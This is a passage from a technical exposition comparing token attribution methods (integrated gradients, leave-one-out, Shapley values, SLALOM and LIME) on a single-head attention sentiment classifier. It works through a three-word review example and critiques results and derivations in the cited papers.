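Edin and colleagues say that fixing the weights discards potentially crucial information. A token whose only role is to draw weight away from others, like "food", gets zero attribution. Their own method keeps the logit route but recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which computes the gradients. This makes the weights more equal, so more tokens have an appreciable weight, their scores are less likely to agree, and the pairwise differences no longer cancel. The change is meant to approximate the effect of changing several logits at once. Edin and colleagues say they chose the technique empirically, so it isn't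 exact in the way that fixed attention is.

Ali and colleagues found modest support for fixing attention weights. They started with an input of placeholders and restored the original words or graph nodes, highest score first. A good ranking should quickly raise the probability of the correct class. Compared with ordinary gradient times input, fixing only the attention weights improved the result on six of nine datasets, left it unchanged on one, and made it slightly worse on two, including the IMDB film reviews (0.911 against 0.920). Fixing the normalisation factors helped more.

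### Integrated gradients on a softmax average

Integrated gradients restores completeness without fixing the weights, because it adds up the changes in the output along the line from the baseline to the input. A token's score is its average gradient along that line, multiplied by the difference between its embedding and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough in practice. For the one-head classifier, the calculation reduces to an integral over one variable.

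Take zero embeddings as the baseline and keep the [CLS] query fixed. At a fraction λ of the way, each embedding is λ e_t, so the token has the score λ u_t and the logit λ s_t. Let α_t(λ) be the softmax of the scaled logits and m(λ) = Σ α_r(λ) u_r the average of the original scores under these weights. The output at this point is λ m(λ). Inserting these quantities into Theorem 4.1 gives

IG_t = ∫₀¹ α_t(λ) [u_t + λ s_t (u_t − m(λ))] dλ.

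At λ = 1 the integrand is gradient times input. At λ = 0 it is u_t / T, since all T tokens then have equal weight. Summed over the tokens, the integrand is the derivative of λ m(λ), and that derivative integrates to f. In the example, numerical integration gives 1.48 for "great", −0.03 for "food" and −1.06 for "slow", which add up to 0.4 apart from rounding.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a closely related formula to explain a single attention weight. It scales the logits up from zero, and the integrand has the same form, a weight times the difference between a token's value and the weighted average. The paper approximates the integral with 64 steps.

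The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline puts the same reference token, with score u₀ and logit s₀, in every position, the weights follow the same course as before, because the softmax ignores the common part of the logits. The formula becomes

IG_t = ∫₀¹ α_t(λ) [u_t − u₀ + λ (s_t − s₀)(u_t − m(λ))] dλ,

and the scores sum to f − u₀. The zero embedding thus behaves like a reference token with a score and a logit of zero. With a real token as the baseline, only differences between logits appear, so the common shift that ruined gradient times input is harmless. With zero embeddings, the dependence on the shift remains.

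Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero. In the example, the zero embedding and the text "food food food" both have an output of exactly 0, but they give different attributions. With "food food food" as the baseline, "great" gets 1.04, "slow" gets −0.64, and "food" gets 0 because its embedding is the same in the baseline and the input.

The attribution also depends on the path, although any path from the baseline to the input yields a complete attribution, by the same theorem about line integrals. In the two-coordinate version of the example, one path starts from "food food food" and moves all the logits to their final values before changing the scores. The output stays at 0 while the logits move, since all the scores are still 0, so this stage adds nothing to any token's attribution. Moving the scores afterwards gives each token α_t u_t, so the direct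 contributions are also path attributions. Moving the scores first gives 1.08, 0 and −0.68.

| Baseline and path | great | food | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings, straight line | 1.48 | −0.03 | −1.06 |
| "food food food", straight line | 1.04 | 0 | −0.64 |
| "food food food", scores first | 1.08 | 0 | −0.68 |
| "food food food", logits first | 1.00 | 0 | −0.60 |

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry. This line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two variables with equal values and interchangeable roles in the function. Symmetry is the only one of their axioms that another path can violate, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also notes. But the argument has little force in this classifier, because a score and a logit do not have interchangeable roles, and all three paths from "food food food"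 treat the tokens alike.

One can also integrate the gradient over the attention weights instead of the embeddings. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) does this for individual heads of BERT, starting with all the weights at zero. For the one-head classifier, f is linear in the weights, so the result is again α_t u_t. Along this path, the weights sum to λ instead of 1, which no softmax can produce.

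The baseline embedding for [CLS] is also a choice. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) keeps the special tokens' actual embeddings in the baseline, so these tokens get zero attribution. If the [CLS] embedding instead starts at zero along with the words, the query grows during the integration, and the word attributions in the example become 1.21, −0.01 and −1.04. [CLS] gets the remaining 0.24, which is more than half of the total output of 0.4.

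Researchers also want the baseline to be an input that the network can process sensibly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the embedding of [MASK], a placeholder that appeared constantly in its model's training, and argues that ordinary next-word predictors never learned to interpret zero embeddings or padding tokens as missing information. This argument favours [MASK] only for networks trained with it, which presumably excludes a small classifier trained from scratch on film reviews.

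Suzuki, Hino and Murata compared baselines inside BERT-base in *LIG* (2026). They applied integrated gradients to the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately, combined the results, and checked how well these agreed with integrated gradients on the whole layer. The baseline for the attention part mattered most, and the one for the feed-forward part made little difference. Agreement was best when the baseline at every position was the embedding of the token whose output they were explaining. That token's own attribution is then zero by construction, like that of "food" above, so they estimated it separately from either the zero-baseline attributions or the attention weights.

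## Removing tokens: leave-one-out effects, Shapley values and the limits of additive scores

Integrated gradients compare a review with a baseline through scaled embeddings that correspond to no text, whereas deleting words compares it with shorter reviews, which are ordinary inputs. The simplest such comparison deletes a single token and gives the leave-one-out effect. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect as the reference for judging faster methods, partly because it depends only on a model's outputs. Two networks that compute the same function always have the same leave-one-out effects, so the common shift of the logits that distorted gradient times input doesn't change them. However, computing these effects takes one extra run per token in a deep network, though none for a single attention head.

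### Deleting one token

To mask token j, one sets its logit to minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight becomes 0, and the softmax divides the other weights by 1 − α_j so that they again sum to 1. Write f₋ⱼ for the output after this change. The full output is then a mixture of the token's score and the output of the rest:

f = α_j u_j + (1 − α_j) f₋ⱼ.

Subtracting f₋ⱼ from both sides gives the leave-one-out effect, and solving the mixture for f₋ⱼ removes the one quantity that would need a second run:

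f − f₋ⱼ = α_j (u_j − f₋ⱼ) = α_j (u_j − f) / (1 − α_j).

Deleting token j moves its weight α_j to the other tokens, whose average score is f₋ⱼ. The deletion therefore replaces u_j with f₋ⱼ at weight α_j, as the middle expression shows. The expression on the right uses only numbers the head has already computed.

In the three-token example, the effects are 0.5 × 1.6 / 0.5 = 1.60 for "great", 0.3 × (−0.4) / 0.7 = −0.17 for "food" and 0.2 × (−3.4) / 0.8 = −0.85 for "slow". The value for "food" matches the earlier calculation by direct deletion. Because a neutral word pulls the output towards zero, its effect always has the opposite sign to the output of the remaining text. In the review "food slow", deleting "food" lowers the output from −1.2 to −3, so its effect is +1.8.

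The numerator α_j (u_j − f) is the derivative of the output with respect to the token's logit, from the previous section. The leave-one-out effect is therefore this derivative divided by 1 − α_j, so the two have the same sign. If no weight in a long document exceeds 0.05, they differ by at most about 5%. The derivatives sum to zero, so the leave-one-out effects in such a document nearly cancel, however positive the review is. In the short example they add up to 0.58 instead of 0.4. In "great great great", the effect of every token is exactly 0, because two copies produce the same output as three.

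The formula holds for each head separately. With K heads, the effect on the classifier's output is the average of K such expressions, each with that head's own weights, scores and output. The formula is exact for masking, which leaves every other token in its place. In the classifier of Lopardo and colleagues, deleting the word instead moves the later words one position to the left, which changes their embeddings, and adds a filler token at the end.

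### Replacing a token

Many implementations keep the length of the text and put a placeholder such as [UNK], the vocabulary's token for unknown words, where the word stood. The placeholder has a logit and a score of its own. Let w_t = exp(s_t) for each token, let Z be the sum of these numbers, and let the placeholder have w′ and u′. The effect of the replacement is

[w_j (u_j − f) − w′ (u′ − f)] / (Z − w_j + w′).

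When w′ is close to 0, this is close to the effect of deletion. When w′ equals w_j, the attention weights don't change and the effect is α_j (u_j − u′). So replacing the word with a placeholder that has the same logit and a score of 0 gives the word's direct contribution, α_j u_j. The table compares deletion with two placeholders, both with w′ = 3.

| Token | Deleted | Placeholder with score 0 | Placeholder with score −1 |
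|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.60 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| food | −0.17 | 0 | 0.30 |
| slow | −0.85 | −0.51 | −0.24 |

Whether "food" counts for the restaurant, against it, or not at all depends on the replacement. Training a sentiment classifier does not force [UNK] to have a neutral score, especially if the token is rare in the training texts, so one should at least compute the placeholder's logit and score before interpreting such effects. For a single head, this takes one extra lookup.

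### Shapley values

Leave-one-out effects give no credit to words that duplicate each other, because each word is removed while the others are still there. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, adds words one at a time to an empty document and records the change in output that each one causes. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all orders in which the tokens can arrive. With T tokens,

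φ_j = Σ_S |S|! (T − |S| − 1)! / T! × [f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S)],

where S runs over all sets of tokens that do not contain j, and f(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are present. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens of S arrive before j.

The calculation needs the output on every reduced review. The empty document needs a convention, and here its value is 0.

| Tokens present | Output |
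|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| great | 2 |
| food | 0 |
| slow | −3 |
| great, food | 1.25 |
| great, slow | 0.57 |
| food, slow | −1.2 |
| great, food, slow | 0.4 |

Three tokens can be added in six orders. "Food" comes first in two of them and doesn't change the output. In one order it is added to "great" alone and lowers the output by 0.75, and in another it is added to "slow" alone and raises the output by 1.8. In the last two it comes last and lowers the output by 0.17 each time. The average over the six orders is 0.12. The same calculation gives 2.00 for "great" and −1.72 for "slow".

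| Token | Direct contribution | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| food | 0 | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| slow | −0.60 | −0.85 | −1.72 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The leave-one-out and Shapley scores for "food" have opposite signs, and both are correct. In the review as written, the word dilutes a text that is positive on balance. Averaged over all reduced reviews, its main effect is to soften "slow", the most extreme word. A user deciding whether to delete "food" from this review needs the leave-one-out effect.

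Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, recall the standard argument that Shapley values are the only way of dividing the output that satisfies four conditions at once. The values are complete, interchangeable tokens get equal values, a token that never changes the output gets 0, and the values for a sum of models are the sums of the values for each model. Because of the last condition, one can average Shapley values over heads. The third condition does not apply to "food", which sometimes changes the output.

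Shapley values can satisfy these conditions and still be poor predictions of what happens when words are deleted. If the value of −1.72 for "slow" were the effect of deleting it, the output would rise from 0.4 to 2.12, but it rises only to 1.25. A document of k copies of "great" has an output of 2 for every k, so deleting one of several copies changes nothing, yet by symmetry each copy has the Shapley value 2/k. Leemann and colleagues saw this pattern in BERT and GPT-2 after training them on artificial texts in which each occurrence of "perfect" adds 1.5 to the log odds of the positive class. When they approximated Shapley values for texts that repeat the word, the values were too high for short texts and too low for long ones.

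### The value of the empty document

Changing the empty-input value from 0 to some number v₀ lowers every Shapley value by v₀/T, because each token comes first in 1/T of the orderings. The values then add up to f − v₀. In the example, the Shapley value of "food" is 0 when v₀ is about 0.35 and negative when v₀ is larger. With v₀ = 0.4, the values are 1.87, −0.02 and −1.85, and they sum to zero. The sign of a small Shapley value can therefore depend entirely on the value chosen for the empty input, which would not occur in practice.

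Eggen and colleagues define the empty-input value as 0. Implementations usually compute it instead. According to *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), it is the model's output when every token is deleted or masked. For a classifier with a [CLS] token, this output is well defined because [CLS] always remains and receives all the attention. But [CLS] then also receives attention in every other reduced review. Suppose it has w = 1 and a score of 0. The output on the full review falls from 0.4 to 4/11, about 0.36, and the Shapley values become 1.61, 0.03 and −1.28. The empty-input value is still 0, but the Shapley value for "food" has fallen from 0.12 to 0.03.

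Another way to avoid awkward inputs is to change the game. Eggen and colleagues note that attention weights provably cannot be Shapley values, and they build a substitute game from the weights. In the simplest version, each token contributes the attention weight from [CLS] times the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, with negative gradients set to zero, and the value of a set is the sum of its tokens' contributions. This needs only one forward and one backward pass. For a single head, the gradient is the token score u_t, so the value of a set is the sum of α_t max(u_t, 0) over its members. Because the game is additive, its Shapley values are the terms of the sum, which are 1.0 for "great", 0 for "food" and 0 for "slow". The calculation is exact, but it misses the complaint about the service because the negative gradient for "slow" is set to zero. Attention flow, which *Attention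 Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) derives from a stack of attention layers, also gives Shapley values for a payoff other than the prediction.

### What exact computation costs

A document of T tokens has 2^T subsets of tokens. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) computes exact Shapley values for a sentiment classifier by brute force, but only up to 14 tokens, where each text takes 16,384 model evaluations. The 256 positions of the classifier here would take about 10^77. Practitioners therefore sample subsets, often very few of them. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* describes sampling 2T + 1 subsets as common practice.

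The structure of some models makes it possible to compute exact Shapley values without brute force. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies when this is possible. SHAP is the usual name for Shapley values applied to a model's input features. A tensor network represents a large table of numbers as many small tables joined along shared indices, and it is called a tensor train when the small tables form a chain. The paper proves that computing SHAP values is #P-hard for tensor networks in general, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. For tensor trains, a parallel computer can compute them in time that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the input size. This result extends to decision trees, linear models and recurrent networks without nonlinearities, because all of these can be rewritten as tensor trains.

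SHAP values are harder to compute for neural networks. Marzouk and colleagues show that when all weights and activations are +1 or −1, the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer, but takes polynomial time if the width of the layers is fixed. They also cite the earlier result that the problem is already intractable for a single sigmoid neuron with ordinary weights. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves hardness for networks with ReLU or sigmoid units, even when the features are independent.

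Softmax attention is not among the model classes in these theorems. They also concern a different kind of removal, since the value of a set in Marzouk and colleagues' definition is the average output when the absent features are drawn at random from a distribution. With deletion, one head has enough structure for a shortcut. The reduced output is a ratio of two sums,

f(S) = A_S / W_S, with A_S = Σ w_t u_t and W_S = Σ w_t,

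both over the tokens in S, and adding token j changes it by w_j (u_j − A_S/W_S) / (W_S + w_j). Suppose that the w_t are whole numbers, like 5, 3 and 2. Many subsets then have the same size and the same W_S. For all of them together, one needs only their number and the sum of their A_S, because the change is linear in A_S once W_S is fixed. A program can fill in a table of these two quantities by adding one token at a time. The table has about T × Z entries, where Z is the sum of all the w_t, instead of 2^T.

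Weighted nearest-neighbour regression uses a closely related average, predicting a number from the known answers of similar training examples and giving closer examples more weight. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) computes the Shapley value of every training example under squared loss. When the weights take a limited number of levels, this takes linear time in the number of examples after sorting. Earlier work rounded real-valued weights to a grid, which changes the Shapley values.

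For real-valued weights one can also replace the division by an integral, since 1/W_S = ∫₀^∞ exp(−x W_S) dx. This gives

f(S) = ∫₀^∞ Σ w_t u_t × Π exp(−x w_r) dx,

where the sum and the product both run over the tokens in S. For a fixed x, each term of the sum is a product with one factor per token, which depends only on whether that token is present. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values for weighted sums of such product games by numerical integration, with a bound on the error. One head therefore needs two nested integrals over one variable each, and the work for a given number of integration points grows polynomially with the length of the text. The integral is 0 when S is empty, so this route has the convention v₀ = 0 built in.

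The shortcut applies to the number f. The label depends on the sign of f(S), which is the sign of A_S, so it is a weighted vote in which token t contributes w_t u_t. Computing exact Shapley values for weighted votes is a standard example of a hard counting problem when the votes can be arbitrary numbers. An MLP after the attention step makes exact computation similarly difficult, so an efficient exact algorithm for full transformers looks unlikely.

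### Why an additive model cannot match

The Shapley value of "slow" mispredicts the effect of deleting it because additive scores cannot account for the renormalisation. Leemann and colleagues consider additive models whose output is an offset plus a weight for each token, where the weight may depend on the token's position. They prove that no one-layer transformer equals such a model on all sequences up to a maximum length of at least 2, unless the transformer's output is constant or depends only on the first token. The transformer may have several heads, a residual connection and an arbitrary nonlinear layer after the attention.

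The proof uses sequences that repeat one token τ, chosen so that the additive model gives it a nonzero weight at some position j ≥ 2. Every copy of τ has the same embedding, hence the same key and the same logit, so in a sequence of k copies each one gets attention weight 1/k. The head therefore returns the same value vector for every k. The residual connection adds the embedding of the read-out token, which is also τ, so the later layers receive the same input for j − 1 copies as for j copies and produce the same output. But the additive model's outputs for these two sequences differ by the weight of τ at position j, a contradiction.

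Adding more layers does not help. If the vectors entering a layer are all identical and do not depend on the sequence length, the same is true of the vectors leaving it, so the argument repeats layer by layer. It also applies to GPT-type decoders, where token i attends only to itself and earlier tokens, because an average of i identical vectors is still the same vector.

A surrogate for one review need not handle repeated words, but an additive one already failed on the subsets of the three-token example. For one head, this failure is general. Suppose that an offset b and one number φ_t per token reproduce the output on every nonempty subset of a document. Single tokens require φ_t = u_t − b. For two tokens i and j, the weighted average then requires

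φ_i + φ_j = (w_i φ_i + w_j φ_j) / (w_i + w_j),

which simplifies to φ_i / w_i = −φ_j / w_j. With three or more tokens, any two of the ratios φ_t / w_t must be opposite, and three numbers can be pairwise opposite only if all are 0. So all tokens have the same score b, and the output is b whatever the text. This argument allows positional embeddings, as long as one masks tokens instead of moving them.

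### A fixed [CLS] token

The theorem depends on two simplifications. Leemann and colleagues leave out positional embeddings and treat [CLS] as an ordinary member of the vocabulary. In a sequence of k copies of τ, the read-out token is therefore also τ. But inputs to BERT, and to the classifier here, always begin with [CLS]. If [CLS] has w = 1 and a score of 0, then one, two and three copies of "great" give outputs of 10/6, 20/11 and 30/16, or 1.67, 1.82 and 1.88. The output now depends on the length, so the step the proof relies on fails.

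For a single head without a nonlinear layer and with [CLS] always present, the two-token condition again reduces to φ_i / w_i = −φ_j / w_j, so no additive model is exact on a document of three or more words unless every word has the same score as [CLS]. But the head can come arbitrarily close to an additive model. Suppose [CLS] has w = 1,000 and a score of 0, every word has w = 1, and each word's score is 1,000 times its weight in the additive model. For T words, the output is then the additive model's output times 1000 / (1000 + T), which is within 3% of the additive model's output at 30 words.

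With a nonlinear layer, the network can remove even this error. The attention weight of [CLS] is α₀ = w₀ / (w₀ + W_S), so it reveals the sum by which the softmax divides. A value vector can carry a marker that is 1 for [CLS] and 0 for every other token, and the head then outputs α₀ next to f. If [CLS] has a score of 0, the quotient is

f / α₀ = Σ w_t u_t / w₀,

and this is exactly additive. In the example with w₀ = 1, the full review has f = 4/11 and α₀ = 1/11, with quotient 4. Without "food" the two numbers are 4/8 and 1/8, and the quotient is again 4. Without "great" it is −6. Each word now has a fixed effect of 10, 0 or −6, whatever else the text contains. As long as texts have a maximum length, α₀ stays above some positive number, so the quotient is a continuous function of two bounded inputs, and a wide enough MLP can approximate it as closely as one likes.

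Leemann and colleagues answer the objection about positional embeddings with a counting argument. They argue that to represent an additive model, the layer after the attention would have to invert the softmax for every possible sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with length, so a layer of realistic size could not store all the inversions. But the sequences don't need separate inversions, because dividing by α₀ handles all of them with one function of two numbers. The claim that transformers are "structurally incapable" of additive behaviour is therefore proved for models without positions and without a fixed read-out token, but it is too strong for BERT-type models.

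The evidence from trained networks favours Leemann and colleagues. They generated texts from ten words with fixed weights between −1.5 and 1.5, averaging 15 words and never exceeding 30, and drew each label from the resulting log odds. They trained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 on these texts, with the usual positional embeddings and, for the BERT models, with [CLS]. On inputs that repeat "perfect", the transformers gave almost constant outputs, whatever their number of layers, while small fully connected networks recovered a roughly straight line. This is a hard test for the transformers, because "perfect" makes up only one word in twenty of the training texts and a text of ten copies would practically never occur. But the fully connected networks learned from the same kind of data. BERT may be able to represent an additive solution, but ordinary training did not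 produce one.

### Two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose replacing additive surrogates with the one-head formula itself, which they call SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model). Each token has a value v, which corresponds to u, and an importance s, which corresponds to the logit. Only differences between importances matter, so SLALOM fixes their sum in advance.

If a model has exactly this form, one can recover its parameters from few queries. An input consisting of a single token returns that token's value. An input with two tokens of different value, τ and θ, reveals their relative importance through

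g = [F(τ, θ) − F(θ)] / [F(τ) − F(θ)],

which is the attention weight of τ in the pair, so that s(τ) − s(θ) = ln(g / (1 − g)). One reference token suffices for all tokens whose value differs from its own. For the others, one uses a second reference whose importance is already known. A vocabulary of |V| tokens therefore takes |V| single-token queries and |V| − 1 pairs, or 2|V| − 1 in total.

The three-token example needs five queries. The single words "great", "food" and "slow" return 2, 0 and −3. "Great food" returns 1.25, so "great" has weight g = 1.25 / 2 = 5/8 in that pair. "Food slow" returns −1.2, so "slow" has weight 2/5 in that pair. The weight ratios of "great" to "food" and "slow" to "food" are therefore 5 : 3 and 2 : 3, which is correct, and they determine the output on the full review without a sixth query. The printed proof has sign errors in the logarithm, the step that uses the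 second reference and the final normalisation, but the method is sound.

The recipe is fragile for a real network because it divides any deviation from the SLALOM form by F(τ) − F(θ), which may be small. Leemann and colleagues call it numerically unstable and instead fit the two scores to many more queries. SLALOM-eff uses random pairs of words from the text, so its queries are short and take little compute. SLALOM-fidel deletes up to five random words from the text and alternates between solving for the values and solving for the importances.

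A four-layer BERT illustrates why two scores per token fit better than one. Its output is 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst", −2.5 for "worst worst" and 0.0 for "worst perfect". An additive model that fits the first two outputs must add nothing for "perfect" in second position, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", the same as for "worst" alone. With values of 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst" and equal importances, SLALOM predicts −0.05.

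On the artificial ten-word texts, SLALOM followed the trained transformers more closely than a linear model in all twelve combinations of architecture and depth, though the size of its advantage varied. For a one-layer BERT, its mean squared error was 0.07 against 0.26 for the linear model, but for a one-layer GPT-2 it was 0.17 against 0.20. An additive model with a separate weight for each position did worse than both in every case. The linear model is a special case of this additive model, so the additive model's larger error must come from the fitting, which penalized the weights because the system was unstable without a penalty.

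In the fidelity experiment, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and compared the change in output that each explanation predicted with the actual change. SLALOM-fidel had up to 70% less squared error than the runner-up, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. The additive explanations, including LRP, had similar errors, and Leemann and colleagues suggest this may be the limit of what a linear surrogate can achieve. SLALOM-fidel has an advantage in this test because it is fitted to texts with a few random deletions, which closely resemble the test texts.

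### The linearised score

Some benchmarks need a single number per token, and for these Leemann and colleagues derive a linearised SLALOM score. They multiply each exp(s_i) by a factor λ_i, which is 1 for a token that is present and 0 for one that is absent, and differentiate the output at λ = 1. The appendix arrives correctly at

∂F/∂λ_i = α_i (v_i − F),

which is the derivative with respect to the logit once more. The next line states that this is proportional to v_i exp(s_i), on the ground that F is the same for every token. But F is subtracted from v_i, and the two expressions are proportional only when F = 0 or when all values are equal, which makes the derivative zero for every token. 

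In the three-token example, the derivatives are 0.8, −0.12 and −0.68, while the printed scores are 10, 0 and −6. The difference is clearer in a strongly positive text, where the two can have opposite signs. Suppose "great" has w = 5 and a value of 2, and "fine" has w = 3 and a value of 1. The output of "great fine" is 1.63. The derivative for "fine" is −0.23, and deleting the word raises the output to 2, but its printed score is +3.

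The printed score is still a legitimate attribution, because dividing v_i exp(s_i) by the sum of the exponentials gives α_i v_i, the direct contribution in the surrogate. According to the appendix on experimental details, Leemann and colleagues used exp(s) times v when they compared their scores with word weights from a simple word-counting classifier. Their results for "linearised" scores are therefore best read as results for direct contributions.

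In the deletion benchmark, one removes tokens in order of their score, highest first, and averages the resulting drop in the model's score for the predicted class. These are the averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, where higher is better:

| Method | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (sampled) | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM-fidel, linearised | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM-eff, linearised | 0.852 | 0.801 |
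| LRP | 0.850 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.172 | 0.247 |
| Gradient | 0.156 | 0.271 |

The top four methods are close together on IMDB, with standard errors between 0.010 and 0.014. On Yelp, SHAP leads, and SLALOM-fidel, which had the best fidelity, drops to fourth. A likely reason is that SLALOM-fidel is fitted to texts with at most five words removed, while the benchmark deletes more than that. LIME's low average on IMDB comes mostly from GPT-2, where it scored 0.479, compared with 0.875 on BERT.

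The opposite test starts with no tokens and inserts the highest-scoring ones first. Lower values are better, and on IMDB SHAP and linearised SLALOM-fidel tie at 0.032, ahead of LRP at 0.041 and LIME at 0.094. The main-text caption mislabels these insertion results as deletion, so a reader relying on it would rank the methods in reverse.

SHAP can lead on deletion even though it predicts the size of the changes less well than SLALOM, because the benchmark uses only the order of the tokens. In the three-token example, direct contributions, leave-one-out effects and Shapley values all rank "great" first and "slow" last, so they would score the same on a deletion test. SHAP is also the slowest of the sampling methods. With 5,000 samples per review, it took 11.6 seconds, compared with 3.9 for LIME, 3.8 for SLALOM-fidel and 2.0 for SLALOM-eff.

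## LIME on the attention classifier

No additive surrogate can reproduce the classifier on every reduced text, but we can still ask which one a given method returns. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a linear regression to the classifier's outputs on randomly shortened texts. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), LIME remains popular because it works with any model and is faster to compute than exact Shapley values, although its results vary from run to run. Lopardo and colleagues derived a formula for LIME's coefficients on the single-layer classifier, but the formula needs two corrections that change how to read a LIME explanation.

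### How LIME explains a text

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default implementation step by step. For a review with d distinct words, it works as follows:

1. Draw a number s uniformly from 1 to d, pick s of the d words at random, and remove all their occurrences.
2. Run the classifier on the shortened text and record its output y, together with a list z of zeros and ones that marks which words are still present.
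3. Repeat this n = 5,000 times.
4. Give each shortened text a weight that falls with the number of missing words.
5. Fit a linear model with one coefficient per word and an offset to the 5,000 outputs.

LIME uses the coefficients as its explanation, but in practice it often reports only the largest few. Mardaoui and Garreau leave this selection step out of their analysis.

The weight in step 4 depends on the cosine distance between z and a list of ones, which stands for the full review. With s of d words missing, this distance is 1 − √(1 − s/d), and the weight is

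π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²)).

The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls and defaults to 0.25. (The code multiplies distances by 100, so it lists the default as 25.) With the default, a text missing a tenth of its words has weight 0.98, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing nine tenths has 0.02.

Step 5 is a weighted ridge regression. It minimises

Σ π_i (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ‖β‖²,

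where the first sum runs over the shortened texts and the last term penalises large coefficients. The default λ = 1 is tiny compared with the total weight of 5,000 samples, so Mardaoui and Garreau set it to 0.

Other choices of weights and sampling give different explanations. Sarpong and Commey point out that a particular set of weights, without the penalty, turns the same regression into KernelSHAP, whose coefficients are the Shapley values. LIME's own weights do not produce Shapley values.

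Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth ν, and they show a review in which the word "came" has a negative coefficient at ν ≈ 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports the same problem for tabular data. Halving the bandwidth changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients on a German credit dataset with 1,000 rows and 20 variables. A word can help in some contexts and hurt in others when a model has interactions, and the bandwidth determines how much each context counts. The bandwidth would make no difference for an exactly additive model.

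### LIME on the three-token example

Lopardo and colleagues replace each removed word with [UNK] instead of deleting it. Let [UNK] be one of the two placeholders from the previous section, with w′ = 3 and a score of either 0 or −1. Three words give only seven possible shortened texts, so we can compute the limit of infinitely many samples without sampling. The table shows the LIME coefficients at the default bandwidth, with no penalty, next to the earlier effects of replacing one word in the full review.

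| Token | One word replaced, [UNK] score 0 | LIME, [UNK] score 0 | One word replaced, [UNK] score −1 | LIME, [UNK] score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| food | 0 | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| slow | −0.51 | −0.61 | −0.24 | −0.33 |

LIME stays close to the one-word effects in both cases, but the value for "food" in the second column is an artefact. This [UNK] has a score of 0 and therefore the same effect on the head as "food", so replacing "food" never changes the output for any text. LIME still gives "food" a small negative coefficient, because a linear model cannot represent the interaction between "great" and "slow" and part of the resulting error is assigned to "food". Mardaoui and Garreau mention that LIME for tables provably ignores variables that a model doesn't use, and that they could not prove the same for text. This example shows that the property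 does not hold for short texts.

The surrogate also doesn't match the classifier's output on the full review. In the score-0 case, the offset is −0.08, so the surrogate predicts 0.32, while the classifier outputs 0.4.

### The limit of many samples

Longer texts have too many shortened versions to list, so Mardaoui and Garreau study the limit of the coefficients as the number of samples n grows. They prove that, for a bounded model, the coefficients approach a fixed vector that depends only on the model, the review and the bandwidth. The number of samples the proof requires grows like d⁹ exp(10/ν²), and at the default bandwidth the exponential alone is e^160, or more than 10^69. In their experiments, 5,000 samples were enough for reviews with 29 and 52 distinct words, while 50 samples gave explanations that varied wildly.

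The limit has an exact expression, but it is cumbersome. When both the bandwidth and the number of words are large, it simplifies to

β_j ≈ 3 E[f | word j kept] − (3/d) Σ_k E[f | word k kept],

where E is the average over the random removals. The coefficient of a word is three times the difference between the average output of texts that keep this word and the average over all choices of the kept word.

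The factor 3 is easy to check on a model that outputs 1 if a text contains the word "food" and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1 among texts that keep "food" and about 2/3 among texts that keep another given word, because about two thirds of those also keep "food". The formula gives 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, which matches the exact coefficient that Mardaoui and Garreau prove for "food". They also prove that the exact coefficient is 0 for all other words, and that all coefficients are 0 for a model with constant output.

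The limit is also linear in the model, so the coefficients for the sum of two models are the sums of their coefficients. One can therefore explain each head of the attention classifier separately and average the results.

### A formula for the attention classifier

In their Theorem 5.1, Lopardo and colleagues evaluate the simplified limit for the attention classifier. Write w′_t and u′_t for the exponentiated logit and the score of [UNK] at position t, and α′_t for the attention weight that position t would have in a text made up entirely of [UNK]. These depend on t because [UNK] also receives a positional embedding. For one head, the theorem states that the coefficient of the word at position t is

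β_t ≈ (3/2) (α_t u_t − α′_t u′_t).

With K heads, one averages over the heads, and if a word occurs several times, one adds up its positions. The proof needs four assumptions:

- All tokens in the review are distinct, so the number of words d equals the length T.
- The review is short compared with the network's T_max positions, in the sense that T = T_max^ε for some ε between 0 and 1, and T_max grows without limit.
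- The value vectors of the words and of [UNK] stay below a fixed length C.
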